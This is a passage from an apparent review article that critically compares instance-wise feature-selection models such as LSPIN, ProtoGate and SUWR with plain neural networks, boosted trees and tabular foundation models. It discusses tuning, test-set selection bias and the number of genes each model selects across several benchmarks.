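The plain network did about equally well in both papers on colon, but its results on TOX-171 differ by 32 percentage points, most likely because of tuning. Yang and colleagues trained the network on these two data sets with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 for 7,000 passes through the data, without any penalty against overfitting. Jiang and colleagues used validation sets, samples held back from training, to choose a learning rate between 0.001 and 0.1. This left them about 123 TOX-171 samples for training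 instead of 136, but their network still did far better.

Yang and colleagues had no validation sets for colon and TOX-171. They tried 20 penalties for LSPIN and LLSPIN and picked the best average results on the test samples, while the plain network had no penalty to vary. Each colon test set has 13 samples. Over ten runs, LLSPIN made 109 correct predictions and the plain network made 106. Choosing among 20 sets of test results could easily produce a lead that small.

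For the other four data sets, Yang and colleagues used validation data to tune the plain network's learning rate and training time, so poor tuning can't be the whole explanation. A few telltale words may be enough to classify a newsgroup post, which would favour selection. But the gated networks also used batch normalization, a technique that often makes training easier, and the paper doesn't list the plain network among the models that used it. The plain network's score of 56.5%, where XGBoost reaches 90.4%, could easily come from a training failure.

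Yang and colleagues also tuned almost every method to use fewer than 50 features. They limited the random forest and XGBoost by varying the number of trees, which can make these models much weaker than usual. The plain network was therefore the only unrestricted model in the comparison, so its low rank doesn't show that selection beats unrestricted models in general.

### Why did LSPIN do worse in the second benchmark?

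Jiang and colleagues attribute LSPIN's lower accuracy on colon and TOX-171 to setting aside data for validation, which left less for training. But LSPIN was more accurate on colon in their benchmark than in its own paper, and the plain network did well on TOX-171 with the same reduced training data.

The bigger difference is probably the number of features. On TOX-171, LSPIN used a median of one gene per sample in its own paper and an average of 1,979 in the ProtoGate paper. The second figure has a standard deviation of 2,387, so the gates probably stayed open for nearly every gene in some cases and closed for most genes in others. For the ProtoGate paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version of LSPIN and searched penalties between 0.0005 and 0.0015, while Yang and colleagues used penalties between 1 and 2 in the original LSPIN paper. The two scales may not be comparable, but the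 version of LSPIN that ranked 8.29 clearly wasn't selecting short lists of features.

Details of training can also matter as much as the choice of features. LLSPIN's published code stacks several linear layers, even though the stack can represent only what a single linear layer can. Jiang and colleagues found that stacking raised LLSPIN's accuracy on TOX-171 from about 75% to 82%.

ProtoGate's mean accuracy is only 0.8 points higher than the plain network's, and both models' results vary by 4 to 10 points between runs on most of the data sets. The plain network is more accurate on three of the seven data sets.

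ProtoGate's lead also depends on K, the number of similar patients it uses for a prediction. On the colon data set, its accuracy is 84.0% with K = 3 but 75.3% with K = 4. Jiang and colleagues say they chose their settings on validation data, but the chosen K also gives the best test result on all seven data sets, even where other values are less than half a point behind. This may be luck. With K = 3 throughout, ProtoGate's mean accuracy would be 81.9%, almost the same as the plain network's 81.8%.

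On the lung data, some forms of selection clearly hurt prediction. The plain network reached 96.5% with all 3,312 genes, while LSPIN reached 76.9% with an average of 565. ProtoGate reached 93.4% with 177 genes, but only 70.0% when Jiang and colleagues replaced its nearest-neighbour predictor with a neural network. Three of the four lung classes have only about 20 samples each, which may be too few to train a selector and a predictor together.

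Choosing different genes for each patient also seems to have added little. Jiang and colleagues compared ProtoGate's best setting with one that pushes it towards choosing the same genes for every patient. The difference was statistically significant on only one of the seven data sets.

ProtoGate appears to predict about as well as a well-tuned plain network while passing only 1% to 11% of the genes to its predictor. Such a reduction could help researchers narrow a search for disease genes, but even 76 genes is a long explanation for a doctor. The lists of genes in LSPIN's own paper are much shorter but may be misleading. On TOX-171, which has four classes, 90.3% accuracy from a median of one gene per sample would be surprising unless the choice of gene also conveyed the class.

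### Larger data sets

There is less evidence on larger data sets. Ellinson and colleagues also used their 30,000 credit-card records to predict real defaults from 23 available features. Hide&Seek had an AUROC of 0.770, INVASE 0.771 and REAL-X 0.756, with standard errors of 0.002 or less. All three methods select features, and the results don't include feature counts, so they can't show how much predictive performance selection loses compared with a model that uses all 23.

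A second test, telling handwritten 3s from 8s, did include unrestricted models. XGBoost with all 784 pixels, an unrestricted network and the three selecting models all reached at least 99.1%, so the task is too easy to reveal a small drop in performance.

Yang and colleagues' survival experiment is closer to a fair test of selection with plenty of data. It used records of 538,315 breast-cancer patients with 55 features, training each model on about 51,000 patients. The LSPIN models ranked patients by survival time about as well as the best existing methods when they used more than 28 features, and better than the other methods when they used fewer. This fits the regression formula, since selection has little overfitting to remove with so many patients.

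Oosterhuis and colleagues provide the best evidence that a few features can be enough, because SUWR can't use the values of features it hides. On the clothing images, SUWR was more accurate with six patches (at most 54 of the 784 pixels) than a global selector was with ten. Over the range they tested, it came close to a predictor given the whole image. On handwritten digits, its advantage over the global selector nearly disappeared above 30 pixels. REAL-X did worse than the global selector on both datasets. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect this was due to overfitting through leakage and to the random masks used in training.

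Jiang and colleagues also tried ProtoGate on four data sets with more samples than features. It tied with LightGBM for the best average rank.

| Data set | Features available | ProtoGate (%) | LightGBM (%) | Plain network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, 100 classes | 65 | 77.6 | 75.7 | 19.1 |
| Business descriptions | 857 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 64.5 |
| mfeat-fourier | 77 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 79.8 |
| Vehicles | 19 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 77.9 |

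LightGBM's mean accuracy is about one point higher, mostly because of the business descriptions. The paper doesn't report how many features ProtoGate selected on these data sets. The plain network's 19.1% on the plants is further evidence that it can represent unrestricted models poorly, even in the benchmark where it otherwise did well.

Selecting inputs may also affect how confident a model is. Yang and colleagues trained LLSPIN and a plain network on upright digits and tested them on rotated ones. At 30 degrees, LLSPIN was right 77.9% of the time and the plain network 75.8%. Both were overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 13 percentage points for LLSPIN and 20 for the plain network.

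### Why SHAP's sparsity isn't comparable

SHAP doesn't change a model's accuracy or reduce its inputs. If a model uses 55 features and a SHAP chart shows the top five, the model's accuracy still depends on all 55. When ProtoGate selects five features for a prediction, its predictor receives only those five, so the two counts aren't comparable. ProtoGate's selector still reads every feature.

A fairer test would give a predictor only the features that SHAP ranks highest and measure its accuracy again. Yoon did this for heart-failure patients, and the predictions got clearly worse. This loss comes from using SHAP to select features, so it doesn't affect a hospital that uses SHAP only to explain its model.

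### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Recent interpretable models predict almost as well as the strongest unrestricted ones, but they don't strictly limit their inputs. Eisenberg and colleagues compared TICL³, which predicts each case with its own linear formula, with TabICLv2, the foundation model it is built on. Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points behind. It beat CatBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, in 266 of them (69%). Each evaluation pairs a data set with a benchmark, so some data sets may be counted more than once.

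A loss of 1.1 points means about 11 more wrong predictions per 1,000 cases, which many users would accept in exchange for a formula they can read. But TICL³ relies on the foundation model for every prediction, so it doesn't show that the black box is unnecessary.

Eisenberg and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the linear scores can be from the foundation model's prediction. The limit grows when the most similar training cases differ more from the new case, or when the new case lies far from their average. The formula may therefore be least reliable for unusual patients, for whom the loss could be larger than the average of 1.1 points.

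Hammer and colleagues found no conflict between accuracy and faithful explanations in their mesomorphic networks. To measure how well their penalty makes each formula work for nearby cases, they calculate

R = I₀ / (I₀ + I),

where I is the average squared mismatch between the formulas and the network's predictions for nearby cases, and I₀ is the same mismatch without the penalty. At their preferred settings, R was usually between 0.98 and 0.99, so the penalty had reduced the mismatch by a factor of roughly 50 to 100. The AUROC at these settings was close to the highest they found, and models with better explanations generally predicted better.

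On a collection of real data sets, they report results that are competitive with CatBoost and better than those of the original mesomorphic networks. In their artificial example, the penalty raised the squared error slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0118, when the lowest possible error was 0.0100. These results support Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy much, although a neural network still generates each formula and people can't check how it computes the weights.
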